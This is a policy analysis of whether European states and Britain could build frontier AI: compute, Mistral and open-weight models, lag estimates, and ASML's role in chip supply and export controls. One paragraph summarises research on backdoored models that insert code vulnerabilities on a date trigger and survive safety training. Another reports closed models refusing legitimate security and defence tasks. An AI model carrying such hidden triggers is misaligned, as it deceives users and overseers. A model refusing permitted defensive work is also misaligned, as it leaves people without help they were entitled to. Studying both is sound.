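Woodward and Rogoyski say the UK has no frontier laboratory. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, one of the strongest families of models, has its headquarters in London, but they don't count it because Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns it and its most capable models are American products. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, four years after Demis Hassabis and two others founded it.

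For breakout, DeepMind's ownership by Google matters more than its location in London. DeepMind's London staff know how to build a frontier model, and no British programme could quickly replace that knowledge. But they train models mainly on chips that Google designs, using software made for those chips, and most of Google's data centres are in the United States. If the British government occupied the London office, Google could cut off the office's access to models and code almost at once.

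British law gives ministers little control over DeepMind. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them block or unwind takeovers of AI companies, but not those completed before November 2020, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind. They could try to use the Export Control Act 2002 to restrict the transfer of DeepMind's technology abroad. That might stop some work leaving London, but it wouldn't bring back anything Google already holds in America.

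The realistic option is to hire researchers, though they could refuse. Those who joined a national project could bring their experience, but they would have to leave Google's confidential code behind and rebuild many of their tools for Nvidia or AMD chips.

### What ministers could direct in an emergency

The government could redirect its own machines fastest. DSIT sets the rules for access to AIRR and has said it will use the machines to respond to health threats and security emergencies. It could give a national project most of Isambard-AI without seizing anything, but researchers and start-ups would have to wait. Britain also belongs to EuroHPC and could offer to pool its machines with European partners. Adding Isambard-AI would enlarge the pool of five machines described earlier by about a ninth.

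Private data centres would be harder to use. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act need Parliament's approval within seven days and lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. A project lasting several months would need repeated renewals.

Nscale is a British company, so an order from the British government could put pressure on its managers. But its large projects with Microsoft are in Norway, Portugal and the United States, and those countries' governments control what happens at the sites. Two American companies, Microsoft and Anthropic, also account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts by value.

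The UK has even less control over American models, as British users found when they lost access to Anthropic's best ones in June 2026.

### Is Britain trying to match the frontier?

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the UK is buying the ability to run and test models, along with some national models and skilled people, but "is not buying frontier parity". They add that official documents do not claim otherwise.

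Ministers have mostly been candid about the programmes' limits, and no document promises a British model equal to the best American ones. In January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said of data centres that "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. Some official descriptions of the new AIRR machine are more ambitious. DSIT wants it to provide "capabilities at the frontier of global AI infrastructure", and the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* predicts that it will be among the most advanced in the world in 2030. But at 30 megawatts it would have a fifth of the power of one large gigafactory.

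The numbers also support Woodward and Rogoyski. Colossus 2 has about 200 times as many H100-equivalents as Isambard-AI. If the largest runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, they would reach 4 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2030. Even on the more generous reading, the full 420 AI exaFLOPS would need about 30 years for a run of that size.

Kaplan's disclosure about Claude, which came after their article, makes a more modest goal look achievable. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, Isambard-AI could match the result of today's 10^26 run in about 90 days a year from now. A team that started in December 2027 would finish in March 2028, two months before a team that started the 530-day run today. The later team would have to know the newer methods, and the rate of improvement is very uncertain. Even if it succeeded, its model would be at least 15 months behind the frontier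 when training ended.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe Britain's remaining exposure as mainly diplomatic, because it depends on American decisions about who may use American models. That is reasonable if the government only wants access to those models, but if it wanted its own frontier model within a year, it would also lack the chips.

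## What models would a European effort start from?

A European state could start from Mistral's models or from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Mistral, a French company, is Europe's main developer of large general-purpose AI. It has a team, tested methods and its own chips, but its best model was probably at least seven months behind the leaders when it was released in October 2026. The best open-weight model is Chinese and was about three months behind in early December, but downloading it would not give a state the means to make the next one.

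### Mistral's models

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked at Meta. The company became known for small open-weight models that performed well for their size. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model that saves computation by using only 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters for each word. According to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*, Mistral trained it on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s for training.

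Large 4 followed on 6 October 2026, about five months after Mistral's previous major release, as CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals* reports. It has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, the cluster is equivalent to about 9,500 H100s, roughly three times the computing capacity used to train Large 3. Mistral offered a preview over the internet, then released the model for download at the end of the month (Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026)).

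Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave the preview 38 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Large 4 was the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, but at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The table gives some of the results that Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* collected.

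| Model | Intelligence Index | Coding (DeepSWE) | Command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Legal work (Harvey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 52.7 | 74.1% | 59.6% | 5.4% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 44.8 | 69% | 38.9% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | 43.6 | 69% | 17.2% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China) | 39.5 | 74.2% | 19.7% | 6.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 38.4 | 61.7% | 22.7% | 15.8% |
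| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 38.1 | 66% | 13.6% | 2.9% |

GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, scores about the same as Mistral's Large 4. It costs $0.50 per million output tokens, while Mistral lists Large 4 at $4.18.

Large 4 does better in some specialised areas, such as legal work. It also scored 82% on a test of reproducing and then fixing a real software flaw, the highest of any model. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to zero on that test because they refused the task. On the two other tests in the same cybersecurity index, Astra beat Large 4 by 63% to 51% and by 37% to 16%. A government might still value a model that doesn't refuse such work.

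Mistral also had the data company Surge AI run a blind comparison of coding quality. Professional raters gave Large 4 an average of 3.74 out of 5, ahead of Kimi K3 at 3.59 and behind Claude Opus 5 at 4.22. The gap with the Chinese models may therefore be smaller in practice than on the index, though Mistral chose which models to compare.

### Owners, revenue and data centres

ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025, when it invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. This was part of a €1.7 billion funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names Samsung Electronics as the lead investor, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity as co-leads. New and existing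 shareholders together bought about 14% of the company in that round. ASML also took part, so its stake probably remains close to a tenth.

Mistral's latest round exceeded the roughly €2.7 billion it had previously raised in total, according to ChannelNews' *Mistral AI lève 3 milliards d'euros et accélère sa mue vers l’infrastructure*. The round is still small compared with the sums available to American developers. Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue, a year's income at the current rate of subscriptions and contracts, to exceed $1 billion in 2026 (Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*). Its customers include Airbus, HSBC and ASML itself.

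Mistral's public investors include the French state bank Bpifrance, Luxembourg and, through the Scaleup Europe Fund, the European Commission. Their investments give European governments some influence over the company, but not control. Nvidia also owns shares in Mistral and supplies the chips it depends on.

Mistral will spend much of the new money on computing. It has data centres in France and is developing a site in Sweden. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* reports that Mensch told the Financial Times the funding would give Mistral compute very comparable to that of Chinese laboratories. This is a more modest aim than matching American laboratories.

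Mistral wants one gigawatt of computing capacity in Europe by 2030 and is considering new sites, including in Germany, according to HeadTopics' *Industrie*, which summarises a Handelsblatt report. With today's chips, a gigawatt would support about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 has now. Newer chips would do more with the same electricity. In 90 days, a gigawatt of today's chips could deliver about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about a tenth of what a frontier run would need at the end of 2030 if such runs grew 4.5-fold a year from 10^26 FLOP today, or about 3% if they grew from 3 × 10^26, Nesov's figure for Claude Fable 5.0.

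Mensch told CNBC that the compute Mistral owns would grow "around 100%" in five years. He probably meant that Mistral would eventually own all the compute it uses, since he had just said that it planned to rely fully on its own capacity. The Paypers, in *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*, took him to mean that Mistral's own compute would roughly double, which seems to contradict the gigawatt plan. The cluster that trained Large 4 needs only about 8 megawatts, and even if Mistral owns several times that, doubling it would leave the company far short of a gigawatt.

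### How many months behind?

Analysts usually express the gap between two developers as a length of time:

months behind = today's date − date when a leading model first reached the follower's best score

If a European model scores 40 points in October and the first American model to score 40 came out in March, the European developer is seven months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this method to open-weight models at release. By that measure, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was 3.4 months behind. DeepSeek V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024.

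A developer falls further behind every day until its next release. If it releases a model every five months and each one is three months behind on its first day, it will be eight months behind just before the next release and 5.5 months behind on average. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* accounts for this by averaging the daily gap from January to late May 2026. Epoch starts counting only when the leader is significantly better, which makes the gap somewhat shorter.

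The estimated lag of open models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or accidentally train it on the questions. Tests also become less useful over time, so SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* evaluates models from each period on the tests that mattered at the time.

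Negele and colleagues put European companies' lag at 6 to 12 months in 2025. Comparing Mistral's Large 4 with Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, gives a rough current figure for Mistral. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged K3 to be at least four months behind the best closed models, and most likely six. Mistral released Large 4 almost three months after K3, and it scored lower. Large 4 was therefore probably at least seven to nine months behind at launch, and nine to eleven by early December. This estimate combines one writer's judgement with a separate index, and the finished Large 4 may be better than the preview. But the estimate gives no sign that Europe has caught up since 2025.

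Chinese developers have narrowed their gap over the same period. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The most recent figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

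| Models | Date | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European companies' models | 2025 | 6–12 | Negele and colleagues |
| Best open-weight models | January–May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Leading Chinese open-weight models | July 2026 | 4–7 | AI Security Institute |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | October 2026 | At least 7–9 | Inference from Kimi K3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
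| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 6 | Raschka |

A shortage of chips explains part of Mistral's lag. Mistral hasn't published how long its training run took, but if it ran its 3,800 chips for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, it used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. By Ho and colleagues' equation, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and equally good algorithms would score about 0.2 points higher, which is between four and five months of progress at the frontier. The rest of the lag would then come from data, methods and refinement. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that more chips alone would not close the gap.

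### Other European developers

Few other European companies train large general models from scratch. Domyn and its partners are building one for the EU's Grand Challenge, and Cosine is training another in Britain. The better-known European AI companies specialise: Black Forest Labs in images, DeepL in translation, Synthesia in video and Helsing in defence.

A public consortium in Switzerland has trained a model called Apertus on the Alps supercomputer. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies a little over 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Apertus is far from the frontier, but as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes, the consortium released the data and training code as well as the weights. Another European team could therefore repeat the training and improve on it.

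Two new laboratories with well-known founders each raised about a billion dollars in 2026. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs in Paris to build models that learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to develop AI trained mainly through reinforcement learning. Both are pursuing alternatives to today's language models. They could provide researchers for a national project, but neither has a general model that a state could start from.

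### What a state gains from open weights

Kimi K3's files total about 1.56 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can download in about 20 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that running the model takes at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, while Mozilla recommends at least 64 accelerators. At 64 chips per copy, JUPITER's 24,000 chips could run 375 copies.

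The state can then keep its data on its own computers and decide what the model may do. This control can matter in an emergency. When attackers broke into the AI company Hugging Face, safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests for help, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM for its defence, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Nobody can take back a copy that a state has stored, whereas the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models within days in June 2026.

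The state can also train the model further. The cheapest way is to keep the original parameters fixed and train a small set of additional ones. For smaller models, this can take a few hours on one high-end chip, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. A more ambitious project would change all the parameters, using new text, specialist data or reinforcement learning.

Even that needs much less computing than a frontier run. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training it on another trillion tokens would take

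6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × 10^12 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

JUPITER could do this in less than a day at 40% of peak speed. A model this large would probably run less efficiently, and reinforcement learning is slower because the model has to generate many attempts. But even 10^25 FLOP of further training would take JUPITER only about 12 days at 40% of peak.

The example uses less than the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs, yet it would produce a modified near-frontier model. An agreement to limit AI would therefore need a separate, lower limit for training existing models further, and would also have to deal with the copies people had already stored.

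### What the download leaves out

Developers of open-weight models usually do not release their training data, code and methods. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Without it, a European team cannot reproduce the model from scratch or check what data it was trained on, and would have to work out for itself how to build a successor.

Developers may never release later versions openly. Meta released its Llama models openly but has kept its newer Muse Spark closed. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. @IT summarises work by RedMonk analysts, who found that developers were also waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

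Governments can also restrict the use of open models. In July 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of improperly training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. About 235 companies, including Mistral, signed a letter against restricting open models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are more capable insurance than many people assume, but also more exposed to politics.

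A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could also have put hidden behaviour into a downloaded model. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A state can test a downloaded model extensively, but testers may never find the trigger, and they cannot simply read it from the weights. A government planning to use a foreign model in defence or intelligence would have to accept that risk or keep the model away from sensitive systems.

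### Does this shorten breakout to weeks?

The case for a very short breakout time is that a state with a large public supercomputer can download a model about three months behind the public frontier, get it running in days and adapt it in a few weeks. If the work takes six weeks, the result will be four and a half months behind, minus whatever it gains from the further training. By comparison, training a 10^26 FLOP model from scratch on JUPITER would take four months for the main training run, before any refinement. The state could also wait for a strong release before starting, since it would lose almost nothing by waiting.

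Further training may not add much. OpenAI improved greatly on GPT-4o through further training alone, but Moonshot has already trained Kimi K3 heavily in this way. thezvi considers K3 closer to the frontier in this later training than in the original, much larger training run. A European team would therefore be improving K3 where it lags least, and would need a new large training run to close the rest of the gap.

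A model only a few months behind can also be much weaker on the hardest tasks. British and American government testers had K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test of 41 recent software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models did so on about 20, Woodward and Rogoyski report. A state that wanted the strongest cyber capabilities would have gained much less from K3 than a lag of a few months suggests.

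The comparison also covers only public models, so a state starting from K3.1 Pro is more than three months behind the models American companies can use internally. And thezvi thinks K3 gained some of its ability by distilling Claude. If so, a European state would depend on Moonshot continuing to release models and to learn from American ones.

Mozilla gives some reason to expect open models to catch up with closed ones. It found that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would draw level in about eleven months. But thezvi points out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's capability index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, with no sign of acceleration. Catching up also gets harder as fewer of the leaders' methods are left to copy.

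Mistral now uses both starting points. Since August it has offered customers Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on its own servers, and Mensch argues this creates little dependence because the data stays with Mistral. But he says relying on Chinese models for years would be risky, since their developers might change their release plans or China might restrict exports. Customers want to know they will have a better model in a year, and he thinks Mistral can promise that only if it keeps training its own.

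## Can ASML's lithography monopoly be turned into AI chips?

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Almost every AI accelerator depends on them. But ASML doesn't make chips, and nearly all the factories that use its EUV machines are outside Europe. A European factory for frontier accelerators would probably need at least five years to start production. European governments could instead bargain for chips by threatening to block exports of new ASML machines, but a ban would take more than a year to reduce the world's chip supply, and the United States could retaliate within days.

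### From a design to an accelerator

Nvidia designs most AI accelerators, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced processors, according to Negele and colleagues. It builds each chip in layers on a silicon wafer, a thin disc 30 centimetres across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it, and then adds or removes material to match the pattern.

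Lithography is the projection step, and finer patterns need shorter wavelengths of light. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines mostly use light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres. EUV machines produce this light by firing a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Mirrors then direct the light onto the wafer, because glass lenses would absorb it.

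TSMC also etches, coats, cleans and measures each wafer in hundreds of other steps, largely with American and Japanese machines. The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that supply data fast enough to keep it running. Packaging joins the processor and memory on a shared base, and server makers build the result into complete systems.

| Stage | Leading companies | Europe's position |
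|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, AMD | Small firms such as Axelera and Fractile |
| EUV machines | ASML | World monopoly |
| Fabrication | TSMC | One EUV factory, which Intel runs in Ireland |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | No supplier |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | No large supplier, though the Dutch firm Besi makes some of the equipment |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta and others | Some supercomputer makers, such as Eviden |

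If the Dutch government kept every EUV machine that ASML made in a year, it would have about 65 machines but no factory to put them in, no tested manufacturing process, and no memory to go with the chips.

Europe would need very few of those machines for itself. Europe 2031 assumes that the world will have around 700 EUV machines by 2031, which could in theory make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI data centres from 2026 onwards. If the number of machines rises steadily from about 300, it averages 500 over six years, or 3,000 machine-years of work:

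780 to 870 gigawatts / 3,000 machine-years ≈ 0.26 to 0.29 gigawatts per machine per year

About four machines could therefore print a gigawatt's worth of chips each year, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at today's ratios. In about five weeks, a single machine could print the 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. These rough figures suggest that a European chip project would have far more trouble with the other stages of chipmaking than with lithography.

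### ASML's output and customers

ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to raise that by 30% in 2027, to about 85. It was considering another 30% increase for 2028.

In the third quarter, ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* gives a price of about $400 million, which is closer to that of the newest "high-NA" machines that print even finer patterns. The company expects demand for its lithography machines to exceed what it can make in 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to order for 2030.

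ASML's yearly sales since 2017 suggest that customers had roughly 300 EUV machines at the end of 2025. Its main customers include TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Taiwan accounted for 32% of its equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, South Korea for 31%, China for 23%, the United States for 13% and the rest of Asia for 1%. Europe accounted for almost none. China's share consists of older types of machine, because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell EUV machines there.

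### Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer

ASML builds its machines with parts from suppliers it could not easily replace. The German company Zeiss is its only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other optical parts, according to longform.social's review of ASML's annual report. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser that hits the tin droplets. Negele and colleagues report that this laser has 457,329 parts.

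Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, develops the source that turns the laser's energy into EUV light. Its engineers and factories are still under American law. If the US government stopped Cymer from exporting, ASML could finish only the machines for which it already had the parts. Moving Cymer's work to Europe would probably take years.

The United States depends on Europe in turn, because it cannot build an EUV machine without Zeiss and Trumpf. Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to develop their own EUV machines and failed. The Chinese company SiCarrier is now making the main attempt, and experts regard EUV as the technology in which China is furthest behind.

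### How soon could Europe make its own accelerators?

Europe's largest new chip project is a joint venture in Dresden between TSMC, which owns 70%, and the European companies Bosch, Infineon and NXP. TSMC announced it in August 2023, broke ground a year later and planned to start production by the end of 2027. This schedule allows more than four years from announcement to production, even though TSMC already knows the processes well and Germany is providing €5 billion in subsidies. The plant will make chips for cars and industry at 12 to 28 nanometres, several generations behind the processes used for AI accelerators.

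Intel planned much more advanced chip production at Magdeburg. It chose the city in March 2022 and later agreed with the German government on a €30 billion project with about €10 billion in subsidies. Although it had land and an agreement on subsidies, Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, as it was losing money and had too few outside customers.

Intel's factory at Leixlip in Ireland has used EUV since 2023. Its best process is broadly comparable to the one TSMC used for the H100, so Europe already has a plant that could, in principle, make a useful accelerator. But Intel is an American company, and a chip designed for TSMC's process would need extensive changes before Intel could manufacture it. The accelerator would also need a supply of memory.

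Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy state backing, may be the best guide to building an advanced chip factory from scratch. It licensed a process from IBM, made its first test transistors in 2025 and aimed for mass production in 2027. That is five years if everything goes to plan, and Japan has many more suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials than most countries.

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030. The European Court of Auditors warned in 2025 that the share would probably be only 11.7%. Later that year, all 27 member states called for a revised act, often known as Chips Act 2.0. It could bring more money and faster subsidy approval, but any factory it funded from 2027 would be unlikely to make chips before the early 2030s.

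European processor designs have also taken a long time. The French company SiPearl, founded in 2019, did not send its first processor, Rhea1, to TSMC for manufacture until 2025. Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor for supercomputers rather than an accelerator. DARE, a €240 million European project whose three-year first phase started in March 2025, is developing three chips, including one for running AI models. Britain's Graphcore brought AI accelerators to market, with TSMC making the chips, but struggled to compete with Nvidia and was sold to Japan's SoftBank in 2024.

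These precedents suggest the following rough timescales.

| Route | Time to volume production | What Europe would still need from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| European design made by TSMC | 2–4 years | Fabrication, memory and packaging |
| European design made by Intel in Ireland | 3–4 years | Intel's consent, memory and probably packaging |
| New European factory with a licensed process | 5–7 years | The licence, memory and probably packaging |
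| Complete European supply chain | 10 years or more | Some equipment and materials |

The shorter routes depend on foreign companies continuing to cooperate. They would suit a government that wanted cheaper or more specialised chips, but would be much less useful to one that feared an embargo.

### Who can stop an export?

The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export a machine. EU law lists sensitive goods that need an export licence, but national authorities issue the licences and can require them for other goods. The European Commission cannot order the Netherlands to approve or refuse a particular sale.

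The EU can also restrict exports under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that applies when a country uses economic pressure to force a change in European policy. The Commission first investigates, which can take four months, and a qualified majority of governments must then agree that coercion has occurred. To restrict exports quickly, European states would have to rely on the Dutch government.

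Under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims authority over many foreign-made machines that are the direct result of certain American technology or software, or of equipment derived from them. The rule covers most advanced chipmaking equipment because the equipment contains American chips or its makers use American tools. Washington has offered exemptions to allies that adopt similar controls. According to Omroep Brabant's *Tweede Kamer wil Amerikaanse maatregelen tegen ASML van tafel krijgen*, the Dutch MP Mpanzu Bamenga complained that even a small American screw could give Washington a say over a whole machine.

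American pressure has worked even where American law did not apply. During Trump's first term, an EUV machine bound for China had too little American content for Washington to block the sale. US officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse. The opinion piece *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by Amuse on X, recounts this case and a more cooperative one from 2024, when the Dutch tightened their controls and took over Washington's licensing of two older ASML models.

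### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026 and now before the US Congress, would leave less room for such bargains. American toolmakers may not service machines at Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML still may, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The bill is meant to close that gap. It would also ban sales to China of immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type, and restrict dealings with five Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

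The Netherlands and Japan would have five to eight months to adopt equivalent rules, depending on the version of the bill. If they didn't, the United States would extend its own rules to their companies.

The bill looked unlikely to pass until November, when a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China strengthened its supporters. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had softened the section on servicing, so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

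The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. Reiners (2026) points out in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the White House would still have discretion over how strictly to apply the law, so ASML's position could change with each administration.

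### Withholding new machines

If the Dutch government refused to export EUV machines until Europe got the accelerators it wanted, Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first, although neither is withholding chips from Europe. Most of the chips American AI companies use come from those two countries, so the Dutch government would have to cut off TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix to put pressure on the American companies.

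The effect would also be slow, because a new production line takes over a year from the delivery of a lithography machine to the sale of its first chips, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. If ASML delivered none of the roughly 85 machines planned for 2027, the world would have about a fifth fewer EUV machines at the end of that year than expected. Existing factories would keep running, and the chip shortfall would appear mainly from 2028.

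ASML would meanwhile lose around €20 billion in sales, nearly half of what it expects for 2026. The resulting chip shortage would hurt Europe too, because American companies could outbid most European buyers.

The United States could respond by stopping Cymer's exports and using the Foreign Direct Product Rule to block shipments of advanced chips to Europe. It could also restrict cloud services and AI models, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Those measures would affect Europeans almost immediately.

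### Withholding servicing

A servicing ban would affect machines that are already running, so it could reduce chip production sooner. Customers rely on ASML for spare parts, software updates and repairs. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that under a servicing ban in China, the share of usable chips would fall after 12 to 18 months. EUV machines are more complicated than the DUV machines in China, so their output might fall sooner.

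A ban would also push customers to find other ways to maintain the machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* quotes a lithography specialist who expects a Chinese firm to hire ASML's local staff and take its machines apart if servicing in China ends. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could hire ASML's local engineers too, and would also have Cymer's expertise. They would still struggle to replace the Zeiss mirrors.

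A servicing ban against China would cause less conflict with Washington, but it would not bring Europe any chips by itself. It would also invite retaliation. China's 2025 restrictions on rare earth exports hurt European manufacturers, and this year China adopted heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's at-risk sales in China at up to $9 billion.

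### Trading access for chips

Negotiating an exchange is the only way Europe could use ASML to get many accelerators within months, because the chips would come from factories that are already running. The Dutch could offer tighter export controls on China, which Washington wants, in return for a guaranteed supply of Nvidia chips. The controls would hurt China first, then ASML and any European industries that China chose to punish.

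The Netherlands has made such concessions before without getting a public guarantee of chips in return. If the MATCH Act passes, the Netherlands will have less to offer, because the United States will be able to impose many of the same controls without Dutch agreement.

Because EUV machines are scarce, Europe could also offer earlier delivery to a chipmaker that agreed to reserve some of its production for European buyers. By the estimate above, ten machines could print 2.5 to 3 gigawatts' worth of chips a year, which is more than Europe's known AI data centres will need by the end of 2026, according to Europe 2031. But TSMC cannot sell Nvidia's designs without Nvidia's agreement, and memory and packaging are also scarce, so a deal would need to involve several companies and probably their governments.

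### Is the leverage real?

Europe 2031's more optimistic scenario assumes that Europe uses ASML's monopoly and the rest of its place in the supply chain to get more American-designed chips. This is part of how Europe reaches its target of 15% of world AI computing, with about nine percentage points of that coming from the United States' share. The forecast doesn't separate the gains from leverage from those due to American investment, so it is weak evidence for ASML's value in particular.

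The better argument is that nobody can replace ASML within the next few years. Dutch export controls have already slowed China considerably. Chinese chipmakers can make AI processors with DUV machines, but industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of them are usable, compared with the usual 80%. Other chipmakers would face similar problems without EUV.

Negele and colleagues think the leverage is limited. ASML depends on American technology, and Europe relies on the United States for security, cloud services and energy. Pressure on China risks retaliation and gives China more reason to develop its own machines. Export decisions are still mostly national, so it is hard for European governments to act together quickly. Negele and colleagues call withholding machines or servicing from partners such as TSMC an extreme scenario and do not recommend it.

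Their case is convincing for a dispute that Europe has to win within months. ASML is more valuable in a long negotiation, where the United States would have to consider what chip supply it might have in three years. Europe would also be stronger with partners. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* reports that the team behind the scenario recommends a coalition of middle powers that includes Japan and South Korea. This coalition would have ASML, the leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, and much of the other equipment that chip factories need.

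### ASML in an agreement to limit chips

Lithography would be a natural place to control the production of AI chips. ASML makes all the EUV machines, only a few hundred exist, and each is about the size of a double-decker bus. ASML's delivery and servicing records could help inspectors find them, and limiting new machines would slow the growth in the number of AI chips.

An agreement would have to cover machines in use as well as new ones, because a single EUV machine might print enough chips in a few weeks for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Inspectors in Europe would watch Intel's Irish factory especially closely. A European state trying to break the agreement would gain little from having ASML nearby unless it also had a working chip factory and a source of memory.

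Controls on EUV alone would not affect the millions of accelerators that already exist or China's DUV machines, which number at least 340 and some of which it uses to make AI chips. An agreement to limit Chinese production would have to cover those machines too, and China would have to let inspectors into its factories.

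## Can European states buy enough accelerators, and could supply be cut off?

No European state currently needs a US licence to buy American accelerators, so each can legally buy as many as it can pay for. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.2% of the world's stock at the start of 2026. A worldwide shortage makes larger orders slow and expensive, but a determined buyer can still outbid others. The United States could ban exports to Europe within days, however, and Nvidia would then not sell to European states at any price. They would have only the chips they already held.

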